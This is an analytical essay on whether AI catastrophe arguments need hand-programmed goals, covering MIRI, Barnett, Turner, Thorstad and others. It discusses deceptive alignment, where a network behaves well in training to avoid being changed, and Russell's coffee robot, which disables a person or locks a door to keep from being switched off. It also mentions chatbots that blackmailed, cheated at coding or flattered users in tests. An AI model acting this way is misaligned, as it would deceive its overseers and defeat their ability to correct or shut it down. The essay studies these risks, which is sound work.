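Gustafsson made a more serious objection in the comments on *There are no coherence theorems*. He argued that by the second trade, the egg with the dollar is no longer available, so the agent has no reason to care that she turned it down. Thornley answered that he was discussing what advanced machines will do, not what rationality requires, and that a machine that follows his rule can't lose in this way. This seems right for a dispute about predictions, because one workable rule is enough to show that avoiding losses doesn't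 force a machine to have complete preferences.

It doesn't show that real machines will have gaps in their preferences, or that the gaps would make them safe. A machine could be unable to compare poems with symphonies and still prefer more computing power to less. Another commenter thought gaps were almost inevitable, because comparing every pair of possible outcomes would take more computation than any real agent has. Someone else pointed out that filling the gaps carelessly could create circular preferences. A third reply was that the usual prediction had never been perfect consistency, only enough that people couldn't rely on the machine's confusion to let them shut it down. That prediction is sensible, but more modest than the claim that theorems make expected-utility maximization inevitable.

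### How an idealization can mislead

A text can pass the test and still mislead readers. Writing U for what a machine wants and a separate symbol for what it believes suggests that someone could replace U without changing the rest. Russell's comparison with a car that accepts any address encourages the same idea. The theorem doesn't support it, because an observer can always describe the machine's wants and beliefs separately, even if they are inseparable in the machine.

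AIXI also misleads because its mathematics places it outside the world it acts on. It therefore cannot properly represent that breaking its own hardware would end its choices. Anyone who took it as a forecast might expect powerful machines to be careless about their survival, the opposite of Omohundro's conclusion. MIRI treated this limitation as a fault in the model and tried to fix it.

Yudkowsky admits in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* that perfect consistency usually takes too much computation, but answers that people may still be unable to see any inconsistency in a machine much more intelligent than they are. That helps with predicting what a finished superintelligence would look like, but less with the earlier period when the machine gets its goals, since it might then be inconsistent in ways that people could easily notice. Someone with circular preferences over three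 pizza toppings can repair them by adopting any of six strict rankings, and the money-pump argument gives no reason to choose one over another. A machine that repaired its own preferences would face a similar choice on a much larger scale, and could end up with a perfectly consistent goal that neither its programmers nor its training had determined.

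## The charge restated after large language models

Since about 2018, the more careful critics have accepted that Yudkowsky, Bostrom and their colleagues wrote about machines that learn their goals. They object that in these arguments the goal is still a separate part of the machine, and could be almost anything regardless of the other parts. In modern machine learning, a single training process can produce both a machine's abilities and whatever goals it has. Quoting a passage about neural networks does not answer this objection, because it is more about whether the goal is a separate, explicit part of the machine than about whether programmers wrote it.

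### Goals and abilities from the same training

Ben Garfinkel, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, said in a 2018 talk, "How Sure Are We About This AI Stuff?", that the main arguments relied on abstract concepts and rarely engaged with the systems that engineers were building. He gave a fuller criticism in a 2020 interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours.

Garfinkel argued that the case for catastrophe needs both the orthogonality thesis and the claim that making a machine capable is a separate job from giving it a goal. If the jobs are separate, engineers could make a machine capable long before they knew how to give it a goal. He thought machine learning gave reasons to doubt that they are separate.

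A company that trains a robot to look after a house might score it only on dust, and the robot may then rip open the cushions to get at the dust inside. That makes it a bad housekeeper that nobody will buy, rather than a brilliant one with the wrong goal, so the company has to improve the score before it can sell anything. For tasks like this, making a robot more capable includes giving it better goals.

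Garfinkel also distrusted arguments based on the number of possible goals. Most ways of arranging an aircraft's windows leave at least one open, but nobody expects the next aircraft to fly with an open window, because engineers don't choose arrangements at random.

Garfinkel's criticism works well against the picture in Bensinger's 2013 post, where programmers write a utility function for a simple machine that later becomes clever. It works less well against Bostrom's treacherous turn. Developers correct the faults they can see, so training ties a housekeeping robot's aims to its abilities only in the situations they check. The robot could do excellent work in all of those situations and still have an aim that would lead it to do harm if it had more power. Garfinkel still thought AI safety deserved more work than it was getting.

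### Barnett's argument about GPT-4

In October 2023, seven months after OpenAI released GPT-4, Matthew Barnett asked whether MIRI's writers should now think that aligning AI is easier than they had said. Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, made the following case:

1. MIRI's writers described the problem of specifying a function that rates outcomes about as an ordinary person would. This differs from getting a machine to understand human values, because a machine that understands them might lie about them or stay silent.
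2. They said that this would be hard, mainly because human values are complex.
3. GPT-4 gives reasonable answers to ethical questions and usually does what its users intend. People can see its answers, so a later model that also handles images and other media could serve as the function in step 1.
4. Part of what MIRI called difficult has therefore turned out to be fairly easy, even if nobody knows how to make a machine care about maximizing the function.

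Barnett considered a function adequate if it was about as good as a person. He defended this standard with Yudkowsky's story of the Outcome Pump, in which a complete wish would have to contain all the judgments "you would make", where "you" are an ordinary man who wants to save his mother. Barnett took Yudkowsky's more ambitious proposal, extrapolated volition, to be something to hope for, not the minimum needed for survival.

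He also suggested that MIRI might have overestimated the difficulty because its writers seem to have expected machines to understand language only shortly before they became generally intelligent, too late to use that understanding to make them safe. In 2010, Yudkowsky replied "Well said" to someone who had remarked that controlling the Earth's destiny was only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English.

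### The replies from MIRI

Yudkowsky answered that since 1996 he had never expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting what people would approve of. He said the complexity of human values mattered because it meant something complicated had to get into the machine's preferences. He compared better predictions to smoother ball bearings in a perpetual motion machine. Such a machine would need bearings, but they are not what makes it hard to build.

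Barnett replied that he had explicitly disowned the claim Yudkowsky was refuting. Another participant tried to restate the dispute, saying that if human values are complex, a machine is unlikely to end up with them by chance, but that programmers could now write very short code telling a machine to ask GPT what is good. Barnett accepted this as a reasonably accurate account of his side. A critic answered that code telling the machine to phone a stranger and ask would be just as short, and that nobody thinks that would solve part of the problem. Others thought the comparison unfair, because a stranger is slow and knows nothing about the decision, whereas a language model could be built into the machine and share its knowledge. This is a real advantage, but the machine would still need a reason to act on the answer.

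A more technical reply was that a better understanding of the world makes every goal easier to specify, including the bad ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that describing "do what people value" to a machine with no information about the world takes 1,000 bits, and describing "get people's approval" takes 980. For a machine that already has a good model of people, the same descriptions might take 30 and 10. If each extra bit halves the chance that training produces a goal, training is about a million times more likely to produce the approval goal in both cases. This conclusion depends on the gap staying the same as the machine learns, and nobody in the discussion had measured whether it does.

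Nate Soares, who became MIRI's director in 2015, said he had always considered choosing what a machine should optimize a small part of the problem. Most of the difficulty, he said, was in getting a powerful machine to pursue any chosen goal at all. He also thought that answering moral questions was the wrong test, because a model may know to call an ambulance when someone is in labour and the car has a flat tyre, yet be unable to identify anything that would still be good if a superintelligence pursued it as hard as it could.

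When Barnett asked for a prediction, Soares said he did not expect the next generation of models, if trained only on data from before 1991, to invent something like extrapolated volition when asked what superintelligent machines should do. He admitted that this was only loosely related to the ability in dispute. Inventing such an idea is also an odd test of human-level judgment, since very few people have done it.

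Bensinger went through Barnett's quotations one by one. He asked what problem consulting an AI about human values would solve, when a machine could already consult a person. He also explained what Soares had meant in a 2016 paper by "safely extracting preferences from a model of a human". In a simple version, a programmer looks inside the machine, finds the part that represents a human, finds that human's preferences within it, and connects them to the machine's goals.

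The paper's example of what could go wrong is a machine that is meant to make diamond:

1. Its makers write a tool that finds carbon atoms in the machine's model of the world, and they define the goal in terms of what the tool finds.
2. The machine learns more physics and replaces atoms in its model with protons, neutrons and electrons.
3. The tool no longer finds any carbon, so nearly all outcomes seem equally good to the machine.
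4. Its choices now depend on the tiny chance that indivisible carbon atoms exist somewhere after all.

The machine in this example understands carbon better than before, so Bensinger was right that the paper isn't about a failure to understand. But its makers can read its model, write a tool to search that model and attach a goal to what the tool finds. Bensinger's defence against the charge of literalism therefore supports Garfinkel's complaint that MIRI pictured a machine with separate parts for knowledge and goals.

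### What the disputed passages say

The texts that the two sides quoted contain three different worries. A machine might not understand what people want, its makers might be unable to specify what they want, or the machine might not adopt what they specify.

In his 2016 talk, Yudkowsky tells a fable about programmers who build a machine to maximize smiles. At first, it can do this only by making people happy. After an upgrade, it asks whether it may inject people with heroin, and the programmers add a penalty for giving people drugs. After another upgrade, it plans to make people's brains produce their own opiates. It now understands the programmers well enough to know that they would object and edit its utility function, so it behaves reassuringly, and they are delighted by how many moral problems it seems to be getting right.

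Bensinger pointed out that the machine in the fable speaks English and understands its makers, and Barnett was also right that its makers specified a bad utility function. The fable also gives an early reason to doubt that a capable machine's good answers to moral questions show what it would do, although GPT-4 was probably not capable enough to be hiding a plan like that machine's.

In a 2017 talk, Soares returned to the broom from *Fantasia*, which Yudkowsky had used the year before. Soares called the story "pretty realistic" as fictional depictions of AI go, and said the first difficulty was that Mickey Mouse's objective left out other things Mickey cared about. He also said the critical work was mostly in designing a process for learning values and in connecting the machine's planning to the resulting objective. MIRI's technical agenda, also from 2017, compared human intentions to pictures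 of cats. Writing a rule that recognizes cats is implausibly difficult, but a system can learn to recognize them from examples, and perhaps it could learn values the same way.

| Text | Does the machine misunderstand people? | Is the goal hard to specify? | Is it hard to get the machine to adopt it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's smiles fable, 2016 | No | Yes, each penalty leaves something out | No, it pursues the function it has |
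| Soares's paper on value learning, 2016 | No | Yes | Yes, the connection can break as the machine learns |
| MIRI's technical agenda, 2017 | No | Yes, so the machine should learn it from data | Yes, understanding the goal is not enough |
| Soares's talk on the broom, 2017 | Not stated | Yes, the objective omits things | Yes, someone must connect it to the planning |

Barnett is therefore right that MIRI presented specification as a serious difficulty in its own right, and the replies are right that MIRI did not expect a superintelligence to be ignorant of human values. Barnett's inference from GPT-4 is weaker than his reading of MIRI, because a function that gives sensible answers to ordinary questions may still overrate some bizarre outcome, which is the problem Byrnes found in LeCun's design. MIRI's writers had discussed this problem before language models existed, so they did not invent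 it in response to GPT-4.

But the broom only had to fill a cauldron. One commenter recalled that MIRI's writers had said repeatedly that nobody knew how to direct a general-purpose AI to do simple, limited tasks without it wanting to take over the world, and thought they should now change their minds considerably. A defender can reply that today's methods will fail once machines make plans that people can't check. That may be true, but it is a prediction about later machines, and the cauldron example was supposed to show that directing an AI was hard even when the task was easy. Bensinger conceded that the example might not be very useful.

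A year later, Barnett restated the charge by describing what he thought had been a common belief on LessWrong around 2015. Designers would give a machine a specific goal, perhaps as a utility function written in Python or C++, and the machine would pursue it rigidly even where the goal differed slightly from what they meant. In other versions, someone told the machine in English to make as many paperclips as possible, and it took the instruction too literally. This is close to the oldest form of the charge. The Python detail fits some of MIRI's illustrations better than its proposals, since the 2017 agenda said that nobody could plausibly write out people's full intentions in a form a machine could read. Barnett was also describing what a community believed, which is harder to check than what its leading writers published.

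### Turner, Pope and Belrose on how training works

Barnett mainly disputed how hard it is to specify a goal, while Alex Turner disputed Bostrom's assumption that reinforcement learning gives a machine the final goal of maximizing reward. Turner argued in "Reward Is Not the Optimization Target" (2022) that the method does not necessarily produce this goal, and he later criticized *Superintelligence* for assuming that it does.

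In one common kind of reinforcement learning, the training procedure changes the network after each action by roughly this amount:

change in θ = α · R · ∇ log π(a | s)

Here θ stands for the numbers that make up the network, and π(a | s) is the probability that it takes action a in situation s. The term ∇ log π(a | s) gives the direction in which to change those numbers to make the action more likely. R is the reward that followed the action, and α sets the size of the step. If a robot gets a reward of 1 for putting a can in the bin, the procedure makes it more likely to do so again. The procedure uses the reward, but the robot may never receive it as an input. The robot could come to care about tidy floors, cans or nothing. If it has never tampered with its reward, training has never strengthened tampering.

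Turner is right that Bostrom's claim doesn't hold in general. The claim is more plausible for a machine that chooses whichever plan it predicts will earn the most reward, and some designs work this way. Turner's argument also weakens the hope that a good reward will produce a good goal. Yudkowsky used evolution to make much the same point in 2007, so he and Turner agree that the training score need not become the goal, though they disagree about how bad the result is likely to be.

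Quintin Pope attacked the comparison with evolution in *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* (2023), a reply to a podcast interview. He also argued that deep learning systems have repeatedly improved more through larger models and more data than through changes in design. If this continues, machines will gain abilities through further training, which also shapes their aims, and less by redesigning themselves around goals they already have.

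Pope and Nora Belrose, who leads research at the AI group EleutherAI, then criticized arguments that count possible goals in "Counting Arguments Provide No Evidence for AI Doom" (2024). According to these arguments, many goals would lead a machine to behave well in training, and most of them would be bad for people once the machine was powerful, so a trained machine will probably have a bad one. Belrose and Pope applied the same reasoning to ordinary networks. The great majority of networks that fit a set of training examples perfectly would do no better than chance on new ones. By the same reasoning, trained networks should be useless outside training, but they plainly aren't.

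This is a good objection to Yudkowsky's count of possible concepts in *Magical Categories*. It doesn't show that training favours good goals, because a network can classify new photographs accurately while relying on patterns no person would use. Researchers can make such a network misidentify an object by changing a picture in ways people cannot see.

Belrose and Pope also argued that models learn common moral judgments early, before they can plan a deception. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, had suggested something similar about children in *Alexander and Yudkowsky on AGI goals*. He imagined a small boy whose parents punish him for stealing a cookie. The boy's brain could learn "never steal" or "don't steal if you'll get caught". At five, he gets caught even when he expects not to, so the first rule works better, and he may keep it after he is clever enough to get away with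 stealing. Yudkowsky replied that the Soviets had believed in this kind of psychology, which leaves out innate instincts, and had failed to create the New Soviet Human. His reply shows that reward cannot teach people anything whatsoever. But Alexander needed only the weaker claim that rules learned early sometimes last, which seems true of many adults.

### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025) describes trained goals as complicated preferences that nobody can predict from what the developers wanted and that will almost certainly conflict with ours. Because the book's argument is about trained goals, a critic can't answer it by saying that nobody programs goals any more.

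Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, therefore attacked the argument about training itself. The three founded Mechanize, a company that wants AI to automate work, and they begin by saying that their critics accuse them of destroying the world. They complain that Yudkowsky and Soares rely on parables and offer almost no evidence that present methods produce alien motives. The online appendix to Yudkowsky and Soares's book lists chatbots that blackmailed people in tests, cheated at coding, flattered users or praised Hitler. Barnett and colleagues reply that people do all of these things, so the examples are better evidence of human drives than of alien ones.

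They also give a more specific reason to reject the comparison with evolution. Natural selection can change only the genome, which contains none of what an animal learns during its life. Training can adjust every connection in a network directly, so they think it resembles a child's learning more than it resembles evolution. They conclude that "You do get what you train for," since someone who grows up in a culture that condemns lending at interest will probably condemn it too.

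The difference should make people less confident in predictions that rest on evolution alone. The lending example supports a narrower conclusion. Upbringing predicts quite well what people will call wrong but less well what they will do, as one reader of the essay noted about cultures that condemn sex outside marriage. Direct access to every connection also lets training change a machine's behaviour without the developers learning which motive produced the change.

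Yudkowsky and Soares warn that a chatbot's friendliness is weak evidence about its motives, because its developers trained it until it sounded friendly. Barnett and colleagues answer that one could equally suspect a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office of planning to poison everyone. We trust the coworker partly because we know a great deal about people's motives in general. The comparison assumes that this knowledge applies to machines, which the two sides dispute. The essay's remark that people rarely, if ever, catch AIs plotting to kill everyone also predates the 2026 incidents that LeCun blamed on leaky sandboxes, although none of those was such a plot.

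Some readers on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that a logical argument about future machines can be sound before anyone can test it. Another thought the question of alien preferences was a distraction, because a single superintelligent human would also be dangerous. A reader elsewhere cited several chatbots' fascination with spirals as a drive with no obvious human counterpart. The point about a superintelligent human seems the most damaging, because even if Barnett and colleagues are right that AI systems have human drives, their own examples of those drives include blackmail and admiration for Hitler.

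In *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky* (2025), the legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein agree that the older arguments fit language models badly. They say those arguments treated a machine's goal as a random draw from all possible goals, whereas a system that imitates people will probably acquire roughly human ones. They find it hard to imagine a chatbot endlessly counting and recounting the paperclips it has fetched. But they argue that language models could become less human through a second stage of training, now in use, that rewards long chains of reasoning ending in correct answers. Similar training led the game-playing program AlphaZero to develop strategies that people found alien.

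They also think that human-like machines could be dangerous in the way people are, because people and machines might fight over scarce resources as people sometimes do with each other. Part of their remedy is to let sufficiently capable AI systems own property, make contracts and bring certain lawsuits, so that the systems have more to gain from cooperating. Neither the danger nor the remedy requires a programmed goal. These rights would make little difference to a true paperclip maximizer, though, which would keep a contract only while doing so produced more paperclips.

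In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), Francis Heylighen, who studies complex systems in Brussels, goes further and argues that orthogonality does not apply to language models at all. He reasons that a model learns people's values from the same text that teaches it facts. If asked to complete the sentence "Killing innocent people is", it will almost certainly continue with a condemnation. If asked to design the best possible paperclip factory, it won't suggest human flesh as a raw material, because nothing in its training makes that a plausible next step.

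Heylighen adds that a machine with one rigid goal could not be intelligent in the real world. A chess player with about 30 possible moves on each of 60 turns faces about 4 × 10^88 possible games. A 500-word answer drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words has 10^2000 possible versions. No computer could score them all, so an intelligent system has to ignore most possibilities from the start. He thinks that such a system uses its values to filter them, so a machine with only one goal would have no way to choose what to consider.

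The arithmetic is right, but chess and Go programs are counterexamples to the conclusion. AlphaGo learned which moves were worth considering, although its only objective was to win. A machine needs to learn what is relevant to its goal, but this knowledge need not include concern for people. Heylighen also accepts that a model trying to save its user's job might look for evidence it could use to blackmail the user's boss. He thinks guardrails can prevent this. But blackmail is a plausible next step because people have written so much about it, so learning from human text does not by itself filter out harmful means.

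### Failed forecasts and revised arguments

Since 2023, people debating this charge have often confused whether the classical authors predicted how AI would develop with whether those authors have since changed their argument.

Their record on the first question is poor. Bensinger has said that he and Yudkowsky did not expect AI to handle language as well as GPT-3 or GPT-4 before it could match people in general science. Yudkowsky wrote that nobody had predicted GPT-4, and that MIRI had therefore not worded its explanations to prevent the misreadings that followed. He added that the intermediate stages are harder to predict than the end point. That is a fair defence of a claim about superintelligence, but it also limits what anyone should infer about earlier machines from MIRI's examples.

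The answer to the second question is mixed. The distinction between knowing and caring appears throughout the older texts, and the comparison with evolution dates from 2007. But the public talks of 2016 and 2017 mainly used examples of badly specified objectives, while the 2025 book is about preferences that nobody specified. Bensinger's phrase about the genie has also changed meaning. As Barnett observed, the genie of 2013 cares intensely about the goal its programmers wrote but not about what they meant by it. Defenders now use the phrase for a machine that never adopted the intended goal.

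A reviewer of Barnett's post thought that many people, himself included, had changed their minds without noticing. He recalled that in 2007 they believed only a superintelligence could put approximate human values into a usable form, and that it would kill everyone before anyone could use them. By 2023 an ordinary language model could put those values into a usable form. He found the defensive replies disappointing and suggested that people in middle age find it harder to remember what they used to believe.

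Barnett and colleagues treat the shift as a sign that the theory can be made to fit any evidence. They say it makes no difference whether Yudkowsky and Soares reinterpreted their old claims or had always been too vague to be wrong. A third possibility is that the two men kept their conclusion and now support it with a different argument. They are entitled to do that, but the argument about training then needs its own evidence, and the age of the conclusion doesn't count in its favour. Barnett himself wrote in 2023 that MIRI's current arguments mattered far more than whether MIRI had been mistaken ten years earlier.

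## Whether the risk argument needs a programmed goal

Even if every classical author had pictured a programmer typing in a goal, the risk argument could still be sound. The argument has four steps: people build a capable planner with final goals; those goals differ from what people want; almost any goal gives the machine reason to gain resources and avoid shutdown; and the machine can act on those reasons against human resistance. Dropping the six claims one at a time shows which steps need them.

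| Claim dropped | What happens to the argument | What could fill the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Authorship | Step 2 can't rely on people leaving things out of a written goal | Evidence that training produces the wrong goal |
| Singleness | Step 3 no longer leads straight to disaster | A reason to think the machine gives people's control too little weight |
| Fixity | People might correct the goal in time | A machine that protects its goal from correction |
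| Explicitness | No step fails | Nothing needed |
| Literalism | No step fails, though some illustrations do | Nothing needed |
| Coherence | Steps 1 and 3 lose their main support | Training that instils resource-seeking directly |

### Authorship, literalism and explicitness

If nobody writes the machine's goal, a bad goal can't come from a programmer leaving something out, so step 2 needs a different reason to expect one. The usual reason is faulty generalization, which is what went wrong with the robot vacuum that covered its bin sensor. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) describes a toy experiment in which an agent earned rewards for opening boxes and used up one key per box. In training there were more boxes than keys, so it made sense to pick up every key. In testing there were more keys than boxes, but the agent still skilfully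 collected keys, most of which were useless. The researchers had rewarded the right thing, and nobody had programmed the agent to collect keys.

People still write or shape the reward in many trained systems, and they can do it badly. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, cites an agent that was rewarded for minimizing the number of unwatered tomatoes it could see, and that blocked its view by putting a bucket over its head.

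But Thorstad thinks examples like these aren't enough to support step 2. He readily sees how a goal could go disastrously wrong if people had to reduce it to a simple instruction and hard-code it, but says we can't assume that a superintelligent machine would need to get its goals that way. He asked GPT-4o whether, if it were a superintelligent computer with the sole aim of curing cancer as fast as possible, it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research, as in one of Russell's examples. It refused and replied that it would aim to save lives without causing unnecessary harm. He also expects systems to make fewer mistakes in generalization as they train on a wider range of situations, just as people do with wider experience, and says that no known mistake of this kind is nearly severe enough to cause a catastrophe.

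The chatbot's answer is weak evidence, because the risk writers expected a capable machine to know what people would want to hear. The point about severity is stronger. An agent that hoards keys in a simple game shows that training can produce an unintended aim, but not how bad the unintended aims of a far more capable system would be. If nobody programs the goal by hand, step 2 becomes a claim about how particular training methods generalize, and testing that claim requires experiments.

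The risk argument depends much less on the claim that an AI would take its instructions literally. The key collector never received an instruction, so it didn't misread one. Dropping the claim removes some famous stories but leaves all four steps of the argument in place.

The argument also does not require the goal to be explicit, provided the machine compares outcomes somehow. Ngo and colleagues use an agent called PlaNet as an example of a system whose goal would be fairly easy to find. It generates many possible sequences of actions, predicts what each would lead to, and scores the predictions with a separate learned reward model. A single network could do something similar without a separate part for the scores. Ngo and colleagues say it is an open question how far existing networks do this, but they cite a simple car-racing experiment in which networks learned to predict the results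 of their actions without being trained to predict anything. A goal hidden in a network is no safer than an explicit one, and it is harder to check, which makes any remedy that depends on reading the goal harder to use.

### Fixity

In the classical argument, the machine has its own reason to protect its goal, so the builders don't have to make the goal permanent. Training complicates this because it keeps changing the goal while the machine is still too weak to resist. If people can keep correcting the goal until it is right, a bad goal is an ordinary fault, much as LeCun expects.

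Hubinger and his colleagues had already described a system that behaves well only because it is in training, and Ngo and colleagues show how this behavior, which they call deceptive alignment, could let a bad goal survive. Suppose training rewards action X, but a network has come to prefer the results of action Y. If the network looks only one move ahead, it chooses Y, scores badly, and training changes it until it chooses X. If it looks further ahead and knows it is in training, it can choose X for now, avoid being changed, and choose Y once training has ended. Its high scores then reinforce the preference that led it to behave well.

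This can replace fixity in the argument, but only if the network becomes capable of such a plan before training has corrected its goal. The paper reports that an early-2023 version of GPT-4 correctly answered 85% of a set of questions about its own situation, including its architecture and training. In another test, it correctly identified which news articles could have been part of its training data. A system that can do this has some of the knowledge it would need to behave differently after training, but the tests don't show that it has any goal to protect.

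### Singleness

Thorstad points out that Bostrom's statement of instrumental convergence contains two claims. One is that certain means, such as resources, would help with a wide range of goals. The other is that many intelligent agents will therefore pursue them. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people's welfare, fairness and the law.

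Disaster also requires the machine to pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. A machine that values people drinking green tea slightly too much has a goal its makers didn't want, but this is no reason to fear it. Thorstad describes two kinds of machine that would be dangerous enough. One gives far too little weight to the harm of disempowering people. The other values something else so highly that an achievable amount of it would outweigh that harm.

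A paperclip maximizer meets the first description because it gives no weight to anything except paperclips. For a machine with many goals, someone has to argue that it would give too little weight to the goals that count against taking power. The need for that further argument is a gap in any version that moves from "power would be useful to it" to "it would take power from everyone".

Ngo and colleagues try to fill the gap with what Yudkowsky called the nearest unblocked strategy. They imagine a system that has learned to value both honesty and making as much money as possible. If its idea of honesty differs even slightly from ours, some of the many possible money-making strategies will count as honest by its standards but not by ours, and the harder it searches, the more likely it is to find one. This reply is persuasive for a system that pushes one goal as far as the others allow, but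 less so for one that wants a moderate amount of money and stops searching once it has a decent plan.

### Coherence

Dropping the assumption of coherence weakens the risk argument most. In Grace's example, one person wants everything to be red and another wants everything to be a cube, so red cubes could satisfy them both. But if each project might fail for lack of energy, and each person wants to pursue it as far as possible, they will fight over the energy. Someone who just likes to paint things red occasionally has no reason to fight over it.

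A machine that only sometimes favours an outcome might not necessarily want control over everything that affects that outcome. Step 3 would then need another reason to expect the machine to seek control. Ngo and colleagues suggest one when they note that many real tasks require resources, so training on many tasks could repeatedly reinforce acquiring them. The machine might then seek resources out of something like habit, without working out that they would help it achieve a final goal. This argument would depend on what training rewards, and neither Omohundro's reasoning nor the coherence theorems would support it.

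### The coffee robot's sums

Russell's coffee robot, from the *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, makes the dependence on coherence easier to see. Suppose that delivering the coffee is worth 1 to the robot and nothing else is worth anything. There is a 0.01 chance that a person will switch it off on the way, and it can press a button that disables the person first. It compares two plans:

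- Leave the switch alone: 0.99 × 1 = 0.99
- Disable the person: 1 × 1 = 1

The robot disables the person. The advantage of doing so is only 0.01, so any penalty larger than that would reverse its choice. LeCun proposed adding safeguard terms to the objective. With a penalty of 10 for disabling anyone, disabling the person is worth 1 − 10 = −9, and the robot leaves the person alone.

But the robot might also be able to lock the kitchen door so that nobody can reach the switch, an action its makers didn't list. The penalty wouldn't apply, so locking the door would be worth 1, which is still better than 0.99. Zador's force field around the switch would have the same effect. He compared killing people for coffee to solving X + Y = 4 with X = 642 and Y = −638, a correct solution that nobody would think of first. That is a fair reason to expect the robot to lock the door rather than kill anyone,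 but either action would remove the means of correcting it.

A broadly worded penalty would work better than a list. If the robot thinks there is a probability q that the penalty covers a particular trick, the trick is worth 1 − 10q, which is more than 0.99 only if q is below 0.001. The safeguard therefore deters everything except tricks the robot is almost certain it doesn't cover. That may be good enough with a weak planner, but a strong one will tend to find the exceptions, as Byrnes argued about LeCun's design.

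The length of the job also matters, because LeCun's point that the robot stops needing to survive once it has delivered the coffee applies only to a single delivery. Suppose instead that the robot's goal is to deliver one coffee a day for ten years, or 3,650 coffees, and that the 0.01 chance is of being switched off for good before the first. Leaving the switch alone is worth 0.99 × 3,650 = 3,613.5, while disabling the person is worth 3,650 − 10 = 3,640. The penalty of 10 was a thousand times the expected gain from disabling the person when there was only one coffee to deliver, but that gain is now 36.5, so the penalty is too small to deter the robot.

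None of these sums depends on where the 1 came from. A programmer could have typed it in, or the robot could have been trained on thousands of deliveries and ended up preferring a full cup on the desk to an empty one, with the preference spread across its whole network. An observer who wrote down 1 for the full cup and 0 for the empty one for the trained robot would do the same arithmetic and predict the same choice. The safeguard could also be learned, and the unlisted door would then be a case that training never covered.

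The arithmetic does require the robot to have a reasonably stable ranking and to use it in choosing. A robot that heads for the kitchen whenever it hears the word "coffee", and stops when someone presses the switch, never compares 0.99 with 1. If a system wants coffee in one conversation and tea in the next, nobody can do the calculation without knowing which preference it will act on. The robot also has to understand that the switch can stop it from fetching the coffee, because otherwise it has no reason to guard the switch.

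### Retargetable decision-makers

Alex Turner and his colleagues sought a more general result than Russell's example, and in 2021 they showed that, in certain simplified environments, most reward functions make it optimal to stay alive and keep options open. Real trained systems aren't optimal, so Turner and Tadepalli looked for a weaker condition than optimality in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022).

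They begin with the video game Pac-Man. Suppose that the game can end in only three ways: a nearby ghost kills Pac-Man, he eats a cherry, or he eats an apple. There are six ways to assign the values 10, 5 and 0 to these outcomes, and being killed gets the 10 in only two of them. A player who picks the most valuable outcome will therefore avoid the ghost in the other four.

The general result replaces the values with any setting θ that affects how a system decides:

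1. Divide the outcomes into a set A, such as death, and a set B, such as the two fruits.
2. Take any setting that makes A more likely than B, and shuffle it, for instance by swapping the values of the ghost and the cherry.
3. The system is retargetable n times over if every such setting has n shuffled versions that make B more likely than A, and no two of these shuffles ever lead to the same setting.
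4. Then, among all the shuffled versions of any setting, at least n times as many favour B as favour A.

The last step follows by counting, because every setting that favours A has n partners on the other side, and no two of these settings share a partner. With the values in the Pac-Man example, n = 2.

The theorem doesn't require the system to maximize anything. In one example, the system reads a number from 1 to 6 and sends Pac-Man to the ghost only if the number is 1. This system has no goals, yet it avoids the ghost for five of the six numbers. The theorem doesn't apply to a system that sends Pac-Man to the ghost whatever the number, because that system isn't retargetable.

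Turner and Tadepalli use Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which the player explores rooms and collects items, as a more realistic case. If an agent stays in the first room because a key earns more than a sword, swapping the two rewards should make it leave to find the sword. This works only if its training method explores well enough to discover the sword. DQN, an older method, never got out of the first room, so no change of reward could make it leave. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better training methods will be more retargetable, since people want methods that can teach a machine many different tasks. They also speculate that sufficiently advanced methods will tend to produce machines that seek power in the real world.

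This supports the view that the risk doesn't depend on hand-written goals. The setting can be a reward used in training, and the trained machine can have internal goals that differ from it. But the theorem counts settings and doesn't show how likely developers are to choose each one. Developers don't choose rewards at random, just as Garfinkel's aircraft designers don't place windows at random. Turner and Tadepalli say they haven't proved that anyone will build a machine that seeks power over the world. They add that the result is less worrying if a system is retargetable only over its immediate actions and not over final outcomes.

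"Power" also has a broad meaning here. Avoiding a ghost and leaving a room both keep more options open, but neither is much like disempowering humanity. Thorstad argues that theorems of this kind fail to establish that machines would seek power on a catastrophic scale. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for many goals. But he thinks the claim may not help much with prediction, because we can't always tell which of two options gives an agent more power without knowing what the agent wants. He thinks it predicts more about agents that have a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. If so, it predicts least about the systems that people can safely test.

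Turner came to dislike how his earlier work treated reward. In May 2023 he added a note to *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, his post about the 2021 theorems, calling it correct in its narrow technical claims but "practically irrelevant to alignment". His objection was the one he had raised in "Reward Is Not the Optimization Target". He no longer thought that a theorem about the best way to earn a reward would show what goals a trained machine would have, and he thought the 2022 paper was more realistic on this point.

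### Machines that imitate people

In the arguments covered so far, a learned goal is as dangerous as a written one if the machine pursues it in the same way. Cohen and Hutter, in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, describe a case where the origin of the behaviour changes the conclusion. Hutter invented AIXI, and both think some other kinds of AI are dangerous.

They argue that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few would accept human extinction if they did. A machine that took control and let everyone die would therefore be an extremely poor imitation of a person. An advanced system trained only to imitate people should be a good imitation, so it probably won't do this.

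Most replies propose that something inside the imitator could have goals of its own. Cohen and Hutter trace one version to Yudkowsky in 2008. On this version, a system may have to decide what to think about to predict accurately what a person will do, and some part of it would then be making choices in order to predict well. Control over the world's computers would help with almost any goal, including accurate prediction, so that part would try to take over.

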